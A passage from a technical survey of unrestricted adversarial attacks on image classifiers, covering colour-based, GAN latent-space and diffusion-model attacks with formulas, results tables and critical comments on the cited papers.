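| VGG-16, trained on randomly shifted colours as well | 89.9 | 69.1 |

The first random hue fooled the standard network on more than 14% of the pictures. As with rotations and shifts, an attack with very few settings was very effective even with random guesses, and training against pixel noise gave little protection.

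Having only two settings limits the attacker more when the goal is a particular wrong label. On CIFAR-10, targeted attacks succeeded for 35.4% of the pictures that VGG-16 had classified correctly, so an attacker could reach about three of the nine wrong labels for an average picture. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong et al., 2019) reports a targeted success rate of only 1.2% for the same method on ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels. Some ImageNet labels, such as "lemon" and "orange", also depend partly on colour, so a large hue shift can make the original label doubtful. The ten CIFAR-10 classes are all animals or vehicles and don't have this problem.

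The brightness that people see can change even when the value stays constant. A common formula for converting colour to grey adds 0.299 times the red level, 0.587 times the green and 0.114 times the blue. It gives 102 for the red pixel and 142 for the green one, although both have a value of 200. Most later attacks instead use colour spaces such as CIELAB and CIELUV, which separate lightness from colour and in which equal distances correspond to roughly equal visible differences.

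### ReColorAdv: one smooth function for all colours

An attacker who adds noise can lighten one pixel and darken its neighbour, even if both had the same colour. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, ruled this out by applying a single function f to every pixel:

- Noise: (x₁, …, xₙ) → (x₁ + d₁, …, xₙ + dₙ)
- Function: (x₁, …, xₙ) → (f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

Here xᵢ stands for the whole colour of pixel i. Pixels of the same colour change together. This preserves edges and shading, and makes larger changes harder to notice. The hue and saturation shift is a simple case, with f(h, s, v) = (h + δₕ, s + δₛ, v).

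Laidlaw and Feizi's colour attack, ReColorAdv, allows far more varied functions. It lays a grid of 16 by 32 by 32 points through CIELUV and gives each point j a colour change Δⱼ. A colour that lies between grid points gets a weighted average of the changes at the eight points around it. The attack then minimises

g(x′) + 0.05 · Σ ‖Δⱼ − Δₖ‖₂

where g is the untargeted form of Carlini and Wagner's logit term and the sum runs over all pairs of neighbouring grid points. The second term is the smoothness penalty from stAdv, with neighbouring colours in place of neighbouring pixels. If green becomes lighter, yellow-green has to become lighter by nearly the same amount. In addition, no colour may move by more than 6% of the range of any channel. The search takes 300 gradient steps, so the attacker needs the weights of the target or of a surrogate.

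The grid has 49,152 adjustable numbers, while a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values. In such a small picture, many pixels may have a colour that no other pixel shares, so the smoothness penalty and the 6% limit probably restrain the attacker more than using a single function does. Laidlaw and Feizi made the grid coarser for lightness than for the other two channels, because a finer grid sometimes let the attack turn the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple.

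### Recolouring combined with noise

Combining noise with a colour function can produce pictures that neither can produce alone. Suppose noise may change a grey level by up to 0.03 and a function may darken the picture by up to 10%. If two pixels both have the level 0.5, the function can darken both to 0.45, and noise can then raise the first to 0.48. Noise alone couldn't lower the second pixel by 0.05, and a function alone would leave the two pixels equal. Laidlaw and Feizi proved that the same holds for any greyscale picture that isn't too dark.

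They tested the combination on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity noise budget of 8/255. The attacker optimised the colour function and the noise together. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of networks trained in different ways, including with TRADES, which also trains against noise.

| Training | No attack | ReColorAdv | Noise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.2 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
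| On ReColorAdv pictures | 88.7 | 45.8 | 5.7 | 0.9 |
| On noise | 84.8 | 50.6 | 30.6 | 8.9 |
| On both combined | 88.5 | 19.5 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| TRADES | 84.4 | 59.2 | 53.6 | 22.0 |

ReColorAdv was weaker than noise against every network here. On the TRADES network, it lowered accuracy by 25.2 points and noise by 30.8, but the combination lowered it by 62.4. If the two attacks had succeeded on entirely different pictures, their separate effects would have added up to only 56.0 points. The network therefore classified at least 6.4% of the test pictures correctly under each attack alone but misclassified them under the combination. Adding the stAdv warp as a third component lowered the TRADES network's accuracy to 5.7%.

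Noise training helped much more against ReColorAdv than in Hosseini and Poovendran's test, where accuracy with it was only 8.4%. The networks differ, but the size of the colour change more likely explains the gap, since ReColorAdv keeps colours close to the originals and the hue shift can move them anywhere on the colour wheel.

The combined attack was also stronger with more gradient steps. It reduced the accuracy of the network trained against both attacks to 14.9% with 100 steps and to 5.2% with 300. Laidlaw and Feizi used 100 steps during training, so the network was trained on weaker adversarial images than those produced by the 300-step attack.

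Converting pictures to grey failed as a defence against ReColorAdv, because the attack can still change lightness. The accuracy of a network that Laidlaw and Feizi trained on grey pictures fell from 88.3% to 4.1% under attack.

### Colour filters

A colour filter gives the attacker fewer settings than ReColorAdv does. The best-known example is Adversarial Colour Enhancement (ACE), which Zhao, Liu and Larson published in 2020. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) describes it as a piecewise-linear adjustment, much like the tone curve in a photo editor. The filter divides the range of levels into equal pieces, each with its own slope. For example, with four pieces of 64 levels each and slopes of 1.2, 0.8, 1 and 1, a level of 50 becomes 60, and a level of 100 becomes 64 × 1.2 + 36 × 0.8, or about 106. The attacker optimises the slopes to make the classifier fail, whereas the hue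 shift relies on random draws. The result stays plausible because a gentle curve resembles ordinary photo editing.

ACE treats the three channels independently, so the new red level can't depend on how much green or blue the pixel contains. A test by Laidlaw and Feizi suggests that this restriction weakens an attack. Their usual function reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 4.4%, while three separate functions, one for each CIELUV channel, reduced it to 8.4%. Other attackers strengthen their attacks by applying several filters in a row. Baia, Milani and Poggioni, for example, do this with imitations of Instagram filters.

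Some attackers use knowledge about colour only to measure the size of the change. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) mentions a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that replaces the L2 distance with CIEDE2000, a formula for how different two colours look. The attacker can still set every pixel independently, so this method belongs to the noise family.

### ColorFool: protecting colours that people know

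A purple face looks odd in a way that a purple wall does not. *ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) builds this difference into a random search. A segmentation network first marks people, vegetation, sky and water, whose colours people know well. The attack then shifts the two colour channels of CIELAB and leaves lightness unchanged. Channel a runs from green (−128) to red (127), and channel b from blue to yellow.

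ColorFool leaves the colours of people unchanged. Vegetation must stay on the green side of a and the yellow side of b, while sky and water must stay on the green side of a and the blue side of b. If the a values of a lawn lie between −40 and −10, the shift can be anything from −88 to 10, which keeps every part of the lawn from turning reddish or leaving the scale. Everything else can take any colour. ColorFool draws the shifts at random and multiplies them by n/N on trial n of at most N, so early trials change little. It stops when the label changes, and it uses only the classifier's output.

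Shamsabadi and colleagues compared ColorFool with other attacks on 3,000 ImageNet pictures. They used each attack to alter the pictures to fool ResNet-50, then tested the results on two other networks. For each network, they measured the percentage of all pictures whose label changed.

| Attack on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method (noise) | 87.3 | 12.3 | 8.7 |
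| Hue and saturation shift | 88.9 | 54.0 | 76.9 |
| ColorFool without protected regions | 94.8 | 36.2 | 60.8 |
| ColorFool | 91.7 | 34.8 | 59.2 |

Protecting the four kinds of region lowered ColorFool's results by only about three points on ResNet-50 and less than two on the other classifiers. The gap between both versions of ColorFool and the hue shift is larger. Shamsabadi and colleagues attribute it to the large changes that the hue shift makes everywhere, including in the regions that matter most to the classifier. The order of the search may also contribute. ColorFool's shifts grow gradually, so it tends to stop soon after the label changes, whereas the first hue shift can already turn every colour into its opposite.

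The low transfer of noise in this comparison also calls for caution, because the iterative method stopped at the first wrong label. Carlini and Wagner had already found that noise transfers much better when the attacker continues until the surrogate model misclassifies the image with high confidence.

### cAdv: steering a colourisation network

While ColorFool relies on a handwritten list of four regions, cAdv, a colour attack by Bhattad and colleagues, uses a network trained to colour black-and-white photographs. The network takes the lightness of every pixel, a few colour hints and a mask marking where the hints apply, and fills in the remaining colours. The attacker converts a photograph to grey, then adjusts the hints and the mask by gradient descent until the classifier gives the recoloured picture the chosen wrong label. The gradient passes through both the classifier and the colourisation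 network, so the attacker needs the weights of both.

The colourisation network also indicates which colours to leave alone. It gives every possible colour a probability at each pixel. The entropy of these probabilities is low where the network is nearly certain, as with a grey road, and high where many colours are plausible, as with an umbrella. Bhattad and colleagues group the original image's pixels into eight clusters by colour and calculate each cluster's average entropy. They then take 50 hints with the true colours from the clusters with the lowest entropy, usually the lowest four, and start the search from these. Drawing hints from more clusters keeps the image closer to its original colours but gives the attacker less freedom. Too many hints can make the result look unnatural, as often happened with 500, because the search has to match the true colours and fool the classifier at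 once.

Bhattad and colleagues also tried changing the weights of the colourisation network instead of its hints. This made the search easier, but the colours were unrealistic and often resembled those of the target class. Pictures altered to be classified as "golf cart" took on a green tint, like the grass in most photographs of golf carts. In another picture, a grey road turned blue and the classifier labelled a car "tench", a kind of fish. Classifiers evidently associate some labels with the colours of their usual surroundings, which may help explain why cAdv works. It may also work because it changes colour without changing lightness. The two usually change together at edges in natural pictures, so classifiers may have seen few exceptions in training.

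On correctly classified pictures from ten ImageNet classes, cAdv reached the target label at least 99.7% of the time on each of three networks. Adversarial pictures made using ResNet-50 also fooled DenseNet-121 28.6% of the time and VGG-19 31.0% of the time. The corresponding rates were 16.5% and 11.0% for the Carlini–Wagner attack, and 5.2% and 8.9% for stAdv.

### tAdv: borrowing a texture

The companion attack, tAdv, changes texture. It compares the picture with a photograph from the target class through the internal features of VGG-19. For each pair of features, it calculates how strongly they occur together across the picture, wherever they appear. These totals form a Gram matrix, which describes a texture without describing the layout of the scene. The attacker then minimises

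250 · (texture difference) + 0.001 · (loss for the target label)

by changing the pixels with L-BFGS. The best source for the texture is the target-class photograph whose features are closest to those of the original, because it needs the smallest change. No norm limits the result. Instead, the attacker stops after 14 steps, or after at most three rounds of 14, before the picture begins to look like a painting.

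tAdv had a success rate of 98.0% to 99.7% against the three networks. Its attacks on ResNet-50 transferred to DenseNet-121 24.5% of the time and to VGG-19 34.8% of the time. tAdv is close to the noise family in what it searches over, since the optimiser can set every pixel independently. Only the texture term and the early stop make the change look like an edit.

### Natural Color Fool: colours from real photographs

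Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, argued that earlier colour attacks transferred poorly because they kept too close to the original colours. Their attack takes its colours from ADE20K, a collection of photographs in which every region has a label. For each of 150 kinds of region, such as cars or mountains, they stored 20 typical colour distributions. The attack proceeds as follows:

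1. Divide the picture into regions with a segmentation network.
2. Draw a stored distribution at random for each region, and mix them in proportion to the regions' areas.
3. Compute a colour change that gives the whole picture the mean and the spread of the mixture.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 50 versions, and keep the one on which the surrogate does worst.
5. Adjust the colour change slightly with 15 gradient steps on the surrogate.
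6. Repeat the whole search ten times and keep the best result.

The colour change in step 3 has the form

x′ = T(x − μ) + μ_H

where x is a pixel's colour in CIELAB, μ the average colour of the original, μ_H the average colour of the mixture and T a 3 by 3 matrix. The matrix must satisfy TΣTᵀ = Σ_H, where Σ and Σ_H describe how the three channels vary and vary together in the original and in the mixture. With a single channel, T would simply be the ratio of the two standard deviations. If the original has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the mixture has 60 and 20, then T is 2 and a level of 55 becomes 2 × 5 + 60 = 70.

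Natural Color Fool applies the same T to every pixel, even though the distributions come from separate regions, so it is also a function attack in Laidlaw and Feizi's sense. Its function is simpler than ReColorAdv's but can move colours much further. To keep the result plausible, the attack takes its colours from real photographs and limits the change to each entry of T in step 5 to at most 0.2. The attacker needs the surrogate's gradients but nothing from the target.

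### Transfer in a matched comparison

Yuan and colleagues ran six colour attacks on the same 1,000 ImageNet-type pictures. The following results used ResNet-18 as the surrogate. VGG-19 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, and ViT-S and DeiT-S are transformers. The figures are the percentage of all pictures that each network got wrong, including those it already got wrong without an attack.

| Attack | ResNet-18 (surrogate) | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | ViT-S | DeiT-S |
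|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1 | 11.4 | 7.5 | 13.3 | 5.8 |
| Hue and saturation shift | 93.4 | 46.9 | 37.0 | 44.5 | 22.2 |
| ReColorAdv | 98.6 | 39.9 | 38.1 | 21.4 | 17.3 |
| cAdv | 100.0 | 40.8 | 41.2 | 34.4 | 30.4 |
| ColorFool | 93.0 | 27.8 | 22.9 | 35.5 | 9.2 |
| ACE | 99.4 | 26.0 | 18.3 | 21.6 | 9.1 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.9 | 72.1 | 66.7 | 53.0 | 32.8 |

Success on the surrogate predicted transfer poorly. Natural Color Fool had the lowest rate on ResNet-18 and the highest on every other network. ACE fooled the surrogate almost every time but added only 3.3 percentage points to DeiT-S's ordinary error rate. The hue shift, the oldest and crudest of the six, transferred better than ColorFool to all four networks, as it had in Shamsabadi and colleagues' tests.

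The choice of surrogate mattered most for the attacks that follow its gradient. When Yuan and colleagues used Inception v3 instead of ResNet-18, ReColorAdv's success rate on VGG-19 fell from 39.9% to 19.9% and cAdv's from 40.8% to 23.4%. The hue shift's rate hardly changed, at 45.8%, and ColorFool's rose slightly to 31.8%. Colours found by random search are presumably less closely fitted to one network's weaknesses.

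Yuan and colleagues ran each rival attack with its default settings, and the sizes of the changes differ greatly, so these rates do not show which attack is most effective for a given amount of visible change.

Most of Natural Color Fool's advantage seems to come from its library of colours. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, it fooled VGG-19 on 57.7% of pictures. Without the library, when the gradient steps could only make small adjustments to the original colours, the rate was 18.6%, not far above the 11.4% that VGG-19 got wrong with no attack. With the library but without the gradient steps and the ten repetitions, the rate was 42.2%, slightly below that of the hue shift.

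## Searching the latent space of a GAN

Natural Color Fool keeps its colours plausible by taking them from real photographs. A GAN can also keep the rest of the picture plausible, because its generator learned to produce plausible pictures by training against a second network, the discriminator. An attacker can leave the generator unchanged and search for a latent code that it turns into a picture that fools the classifier.

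### One number, many pixels

The first layer of a generator mixes the numbers in the code, and later layers enlarge the result to a full picture. A change to one number therefore usually affects many pixels. The smallest possible example is a decoder that turns a single number z into four pixels:

G(z) = z · (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8)

Moving z from 1 to 0.8 dims all four pixels in proportion, giving (0.16, 0.32, 0.48, 0.64). A noise attack with a budget of 0.05 could add the alternating pattern (0.05, −0.05, 0.05, −0.05) to the picture. An attacker who can change only z can't make that change, because no value of z brightens some pixels while dimming others.

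Real generators are not linear, so changing the code can thicken a pen stroke or narrow a building, but they restrict the image in a similar way to linear ones. If a code of 64 numbers produces a digit with 784 pixels, the digit can vary in at most 64 independent directions around any given picture.

### Zhao and colleagues' search in widening rings

A generator turns codes into pictures but not pictures into codes. To attack existing pictures, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, trained a separate network, the inverter I, to find a code for a given picture. Its training reduces two errors:

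- ‖G(I(x)) − x‖, the difference between a real picture x and the picture that the generator makes from its code
- ‖z − I(G(z))‖, the distance between a random code z and the code that the inverter finds for its picture

The first error makes the code reproduce the picture. The second encourages the inverter to return codes like those the generator met in training. The attack then solves

minimise ‖z − I(x)‖ over z, subject to f(G(z)) ≠ f(x)

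This is a smallest-change problem like Carlini and Wagner's, except that it measures the distance between codes. Zhao and colleagues solved it by random search:

1. Draw 5,000 random codes within 0.01 of I(x), decode them and give the pictures to the classifier.
2. If the label never changes, draw 5,000 codes from the next ring, between 0.01 and 0.02 away, and continue outwards.
3. In the first ring with a success, keep the successful code closest to I(x).

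The search needs only the classifier's predictions, so it also works on a random forest, which is made of decision trees and has no gradient to follow. But it requires many queries. Reaching a distance of 1.61, the average for one of the networks tested, would take 161 rings and about 800,000 queries. A second version, which starts with a wide range and narrows it, was about four times faster.

On MNIST, Zhao and colleagues attacked a random forest of five trees (90.45% accuracy) and LeNet, an early convolutional network (98.71%). Dimming the vertical stroke of a 5 made LeNet classify it as a 3. Over 100 digits, the average distance was 1.24 for the forest and 1.61 for LeNet. The distance also tended to rise with accuracy across 80 other classifiers, so Zhao and colleagues suggested using it to compare classifiers when no labelled data are available.

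The second test, on photographs of churches and towers reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, is less convincing. The classifier was right only 71.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The search requires only that the new answer differ from the old one, so if the classifier first got a picture wrong, a "success" may be a correction. Some changes also altered what the picture showed. To change the answer from "church" to "tower", the search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings or turned a tree into a tower. When the new picture contains a tower, the answer "tower" can reasonably be called correct.

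Zhao and colleagues also ran a small study, using 20 digits and collecting 13 answers to each question. Participants thought 88% of the digits made to fool the forest looked handwritten, and 71% of those made to fool LeNet. In 78% of answers, they found the latent change more natural than FGSM noise. But the researchers didn't ask which digit participants saw. They assumed that small changes to the code would preserve the label, and acknowledged that larger ones sometimes did not.

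### Song and colleagues' images from scratch

An attacker who doesn't start from a photograph needs no inverter. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) counted any image as adversarial if people and the target classifier label it differently. They used a class-conditional GAN, whose generator takes a label as well as a code, so the attacker can request, for example, a picture of a 7. Their GAN also includes an auxiliary classifier c, which learns to predict the class of real and generated pictures.

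For a picture x′ = G(z, y), where y is the requested label and t the wrong label that the attacker wants, the attack minimises

−log f(t | x′) + λ₁ · (1/m) Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) − λ₂ · log c(y | x′)

Here f(t | x′) and c(y | x′) are the probabilities that the two classifiers give to those labels, m is the number of entries in the code, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the last two terms.

The first term falls as the target classifier becomes more confident in the wrong label. The second keeps the code near a random starting code z⁰. If ε is 0.1 and the two entries of a short code have moved by 0.05 and 0.3, this term is (0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.1. Without this term, the search might produce the same picture of a 7 every time. The third term rewards pictures that the auxiliary classifier still recognises as the requested class, in the hope that the two classifiers make different mistakes.

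*AT-GAN* (2019) raises the objection that a picture can satisfy the auxiliary classifier and still not look real to a person. To check for this, Song and colleagues had five paid workers label each image and took the majority vote. Workers could answer that an image showed no valid digit. On ordinary MNIST digits, the majority was right 99.6% of the time.

Song and colleagues first attacked two certified defences, which guarantee for particular pictures that no noise within a budget can change the label. At an L-infinity budget of 0.1, the certificates capped the success rate of noise attacks at 35.0% for a network by Raghunathan and colleagues and 5.8% for one by Kolter and Wong. For each network, Song and colleagues made 1,000 images of each digit that fooled it. Workers confirmed the requested digit in 86.6% of the images for the first network and 88.8% for the second. The rate was lowest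 for 1, at 48.3% and 57.3%, and above 96% for 8.

These percentages are not directly comparable with the certified limits. The limits apply to existing MNIST digits, while the attack's success rates are calculated only from generated images that had already fooled the classifier, so failed searches would not have lowered them. As Song and colleagues point out, the attack also did not disprove the certificates, which never covered images made from scratch.

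The next test used networks adversarially trained against noise on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CelebA (photographs of celebrities' faces, which the network labelled female or male). The figures are percentages, and those for the latent attacks include only images whose requested label the workers confirmed.

| Data set | Accuracy without attack | Success of PGD noise | Success of latent search | Latent search plus noise |
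|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4 | 10.4 | 85.2 | 85.0 |
| SVHN | 96.3 | 59.9 | 84.2 | 91.6 |
| CelebA | 97.3 | 20.5 | 91.1 | 86.7 |

The noise attacks should have been easier because they were untargeted, while the latent attacks were targeted. Song and colleagues explain the vulnerability by applying Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument to the entries of the latent code instead of the pixels.

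The images transferred poorly, however. Song and colleagues tested other classifiers on the confirmed digits that had fooled Mądry and colleagues' noise-trained network. A network of the same design but with ordinary training still labelled 95.1% of them correctly, and the two certified networks 77.1% and 84.3%. Most of the digits therefore exploited weaknesses particular to the noise-trained network. When the attacker could also add noise of up to 0.3 to each pixel, accuracy on the other networks fell to between 63.0% and 84.9%.

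### Searching over named attributes

The entries of an ordinary GAN's latent code aren't labelled with the attributes they control, so the attacker can't choose in advance to change only a person's glasses. In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019) used two kinds of generator that allow this choice, Fader Networks and AttGAN. Both encode a photograph of a face and redraw it according to a list of numbers for attributes such as age or hair colour. The attacker adjusts these numbers by following the gradient back through the classifier and the generator.

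The target network labelled CelebA faces as female or male with 99.7% accuracy. The table gives its accuracy, in per cent, on 500 faces after the gradient search and after a simpler attack that tries ten random settings and keeps the worst.

| Attributes the attacker may change | Gradient search | Worst of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Age | 35.0 | 96.0 |
| Nose shape | 14.0 | 90.0 |
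| Age, chubbiness and pale skin | 1.0 | 81.0 |
| Glasses, age and nose shape, in three successive networks | 18.0 | 55.6 |
| Five attributes, AttGAN | 70.4 | 32.8 |
| Six attributes, AttGAN | 39.4 | 40.4 |

Joshi and colleagues concluded that more attributes make the attack stronger, and most of their results agree. But changing nose shape alone lowered accuracy more than changing glasses, age and nose shape in succession, even though the attacker could have left glasses and age almost as they were. With five AttGAN attributes, ten random guesses also did far better than the gradient search. Gilmer and colleagues' consistency check suggests that the gradient search got stuck in both cases, so the accuracies of 18.0% and 70.4% probably overstate the network's robustness.

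The accuracy figures are also valid only if the original label still applies to the redrawn face, which is doubtful for some attributes. Both AttGAN sets included a moustache, which could change how people, not just the classifier, label a woman's face. Other faces had severe visual faults, but the classifier still labelled them correctly.

### Errors on and off the data manifold

Noise and latent search seem to find different kinds of mistakes. Researchers describe the difference using the data manifold, the set of all pictures that a source such as handwriting could produce. This set fills only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. In the four-pixel example, the manifold is the line of all multiples of (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8).

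Adding the alternating pattern to the picture at z = 1 gives (0.25, 0.35, 0.65, 0.75), which is not on the line. The nearest picture on the line, at z = 0.983, is 0.098 away in L2. The whole pattern has an L2 norm of 0.1, so nearly all of the change leads away from the manifold.

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) found the same with real classifiers. They made a data set by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating letters from 1,000 typefaces by known amounts, so they knew the manifold exactly. After attacking a classifier with PGD noise, they searched for the valid letter closest to each adversarial image. It was almost always the original letter.

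They then looked for mistakes on the manifold by changing each entry of the latent code by at most 0.3. They did not know the manifold for handwriting, clothes and faces, so they trained a separate generator for each class, which should ensure that the changed image keeps its label. The search removed, for example, the tail of an 8 and the collar of a pullover. These images were much harder to find than adversarial noise.

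Stutz and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 pictures. With more data, test error and the success rate of attacks on the manifold both fell, but the success rate of noise attacks hardly changed unless the network had adversarial training. They concluded that mistakes on the manifold are ordinary generalisation errors, like those a classifier makes on new test pictures. They also argued, contrary to earlier work, that accuracy and robustness to noise need not conflict, although adversarial training needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match the accuracy of normal training.

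One objection is that nobody knows the manifold of real photographs. A generator only approximates it, so "on the manifold" may mean only that a particular generator can produce the picture. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that their generated letters sometimes left the true manifold and that most of their adversarial faces were not very realistic. The manifold's boundary is also clearest for scanned characters, whose constant background pixels rule out any noise there in real data, whereas photographs contain some camera noise.

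Even a highly accurate network can make ordinary generalisation errors that a search will find. As with rotations, average accuracy is a poor guide to worst-case performance. The noise-trained MNIST network that Song and colleagues tested was 98.4% accurate, yet their search still found many digits that it misclassified.

### Poor reconstructions, narrow domains and doubtful successes

An attack on an existing photograph can only be as faithful to it as the image generated from its latent code. Suppose the four-pixel photograph is (0.3, 0.35, 0.6, 0.8). The best code is z = 1, which gives (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8), so the first two pixels are wrong before the attack begins. In a real photograph, this inversion error can blur textures or alter a face. If the error alone changes the classifier's label, the attack appears to succeed without any search.

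Zhao and colleagues obtained better adversarial images when they refined the inverter's code to fit a photograph more closely. But a code that reproduces one photograph well may lie in an unusual part of the latent space, where further steps no longer produce sensible changes to the image.

A GAN also generates only the kind of picture it was trained on, such as digits, churches or faces. Song and colleagues chose digits and female or male faces partly because human workers could label them with little ambiguity, which would be harder with CIFAR-10.

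High success rates can also come from attacking an unusual choice of classifier. In *Generating Adversarial Attacks in the Latent Space*, Shukla and Banerjee (2023) used a GAN without a noise budget and reported targeted success rates of 92.86% on MNIST and 85.74% on CIFAR-10. But the classifier they fooled appears to be the GAN's own discriminator, which they had trained to give generated pictures the wrong label. Fooling it is little evidence that the attack would work on an independent classifier.

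### Attacks that see only the label

Zhao and colleagues' random search needs only labels but a great many of them. Na, Ji and Kim (2022), in *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries*, reduced the number to at most 20,000 with an attack called Latent-HSJA. It adapts HopSkipJump (HSJA), an attack on pixels, to the code of StyleGAN2, a generator of realistic faces. To make a classifier mistake person A for person B, the attack works as follows:

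1. Encode a photograph of each person, and start from B's code.
2. Move towards A's code, and use binary search to find the border where the label "B" is about to change.
3. Try small random steps around that point. The labels show which steps stay on B's side, and their average gives a direction away from the border.
4. Move in that direction, then return to step 2.

The attack keeps only codes whose pictures the classifier labels "B", so its success rate is 100% by design. The important measure is how closely the final picture resembles A, which Na and colleagues assessed partly with LPIPS. LPIPS compares two pictures using a network's internal features and is 0 for identical pictures.

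Na and colleagues made two choices that hide the inversion error. They tested only photographs whose label stayed the same after encoding and decoding, and they compared each adversarial image with the generator's reconstruction of A instead of with A's photograph. In the four-pixel example, this comparison would leave out the errors in the first two pixels.

Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, avoid most of this error with a simple change. They decode both the original code z₀ and the altered code z, and add only the difference to the photograph:

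x′ = x + G(z) − G(z₀)

For the photograph (0.3, 0.35, 0.6, 0.8), moving z from 1 to 0.8 now gives (0.26, 0.27, 0.48, 0.64). The result keeps the detail that the decoder could not reproduce. If z stays at 1, the photograph does not change.

Latent Geometric Chords (LGC) also searches differently. After estimating the direction away from the border, it looks for the next border point along a semicircle between z₀ and the current border point. No point on this semicircle is farther from z₀ than the current point, so the change to the code cannot grow from one round to the next.

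The following LPIPS values are for attacks on networks that label faces as female or male. Lower values mean a less visible change.

| Queries | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSJA, in pixels | 0.340 | 0.181 | 0.122 | 0.068 |
| Latent-HSJA | 0.052 | 0.041 | 0.039 | 0.037 |
| LGC | 0.111 | 0.022 | 0.014 | 0.010 |

Latent-HSJA makes most of its progress early and then levels off, while LGC continues to improve. LGC is behind Latent-HSJA at 1,000 queries, although Khine and colleagues describe it as better at every number of queries. The figures for HSJA and Latent-HSJA match those in the 2022 paper, so Khine and colleagues probably did not rerun these attacks, and the comparison is only approximate.

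LGC also reduces the problem of narrow domains by replacing the face GAN with an autoencoder trained on ImageNet. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress pictures and restore them. Khine and colleagues used the same autoencoder, without retraining it, to attack classifiers of ImageNet objects, places and faces. The decoder can be less exact because the photograph supplies the detail.

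Some of the LGC paper's claims need qualification. It reports that LGC cuts the size of the change by a factor of six in targeted attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50, but this compares LGC's average L2 distance of 12.8 after 10,000 queries with 77.9 for CGBA, a pixel attack that made little progress. The best rival, HSJA, reached 21.6, which is 1.7 times LGC's distance. In untargeted attacks on a transformer, CGBA's average distance was smaller than LGC's, at 1.7 compared with 3.1.

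They also argue that adding differences expands the search from k dimensions, the length of the code, to as many as 2k. Their proof gives only an upper limit for differences between any two decoded pictures. In an attack on one photograph, G(z₀) stays fixed and only z varies, so the attacker still has k numbers to change. In the four-pixel example, every difference remains a multiple of (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8).

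Adding the difference also gives up part of the GAN's appeal. The final image no longer comes directly from the generator, so even a perfect generator could not ensure that it looks plausible. LGC instead relies on keeping the change small, as noise attacks do.

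## Steering a diffusion model

A GAN turns its latent code into a picture in one pass, while a diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps. An attacker can therefore change the starting noise, interfere with the steps, or alter the input photograph. Large diffusion models can also generate images of almost any subject, unlike the GANs in the earlier attacks.

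### Adding noise and removing it

To train a diffusion model, researchers take a picture z₀, choose a step t, and mix the picture with random noise ε:

z_t = √a_t · z₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε

The number a_t follows a fixed schedule, from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, where practically only noise remains. The network receives z_t, the step number and a text prompt, and learns to predict ε. From its prediction ε̂, the formula gives an estimate of the clean picture:

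ẑ₀ = (z_t − √(1 − a_t) · ε̂) / √a_t

This estimate is poor when z_t is mostly noise, so the model moves towards it gradually. A common deterministic method, DDIM, mixes the estimate with the predicted noise again, at the lower noise level of the next step:

z_{t−1} = √a_{t−1} · ẑ₀ + √(1 − a_{t−1}) · ε̂

For example, suppose a "picture" is the single number 2, the noise is −1 and a_t = 0.64. The noisy value is 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 = 1.0. If the network predicts the noise correctly, the estimate of the original picture is (1.0 + 0.6)/0.8 = 2. With a_{t−1} = 0.9216, the next value is 0.96 × 2 − 0.28 = 1.64, which is closer to 2 than the previous value of 1.0.

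Stable Diffusion does all this on an autoencoder's compressed code, and a decoder turns the final code into pixels. To follow a prompt more closely, the model predicts the noise twice, with the prompt c and with an empty prompt ∅, and exaggerates the difference by a factor w:

ε̂ = ε(∅) + w · [ε(c) − ε(∅)]

### Finding a starting latent for a photograph

An attacker who wants to alter a particular photograph needs a noisy latent that the model will denoise back into that photograph. DDIM inversion finds one by running the deterministic denoising steps in reverse. The step from z_{t−1} back to z_t requires the noise prediction at z_t, which is still unknown, so inversion uses the prediction at z_{t−1} instead, assuming the two are nearly equal.

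In the one-number example, inversion starts from 1.64 and should return to 1.0. If the prediction there is −0.9 instead of −1, the result is about 1.04. Such errors accumulate over many steps, so denoising produces a picture slightly different from the photograph. Inverting fewer steps reduces the error but also limits how much the attacker can change the picture. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) follows an earlier attack, DiffAttack, and inverts only the last five of 20 steps. It also adjusts the embedding of the empty prompt, the list of numbers that represents it, until denoising reproduces the photograph.

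### Optimising the inverted latent

DiffAttack, which dates from 2023, changes the inverted latent by gradient descent. Its loss has three terms:

−λ₁ · L(f(x′), y) + λ₂ · Var(C) + λ₃ · ‖S′ − S‖²

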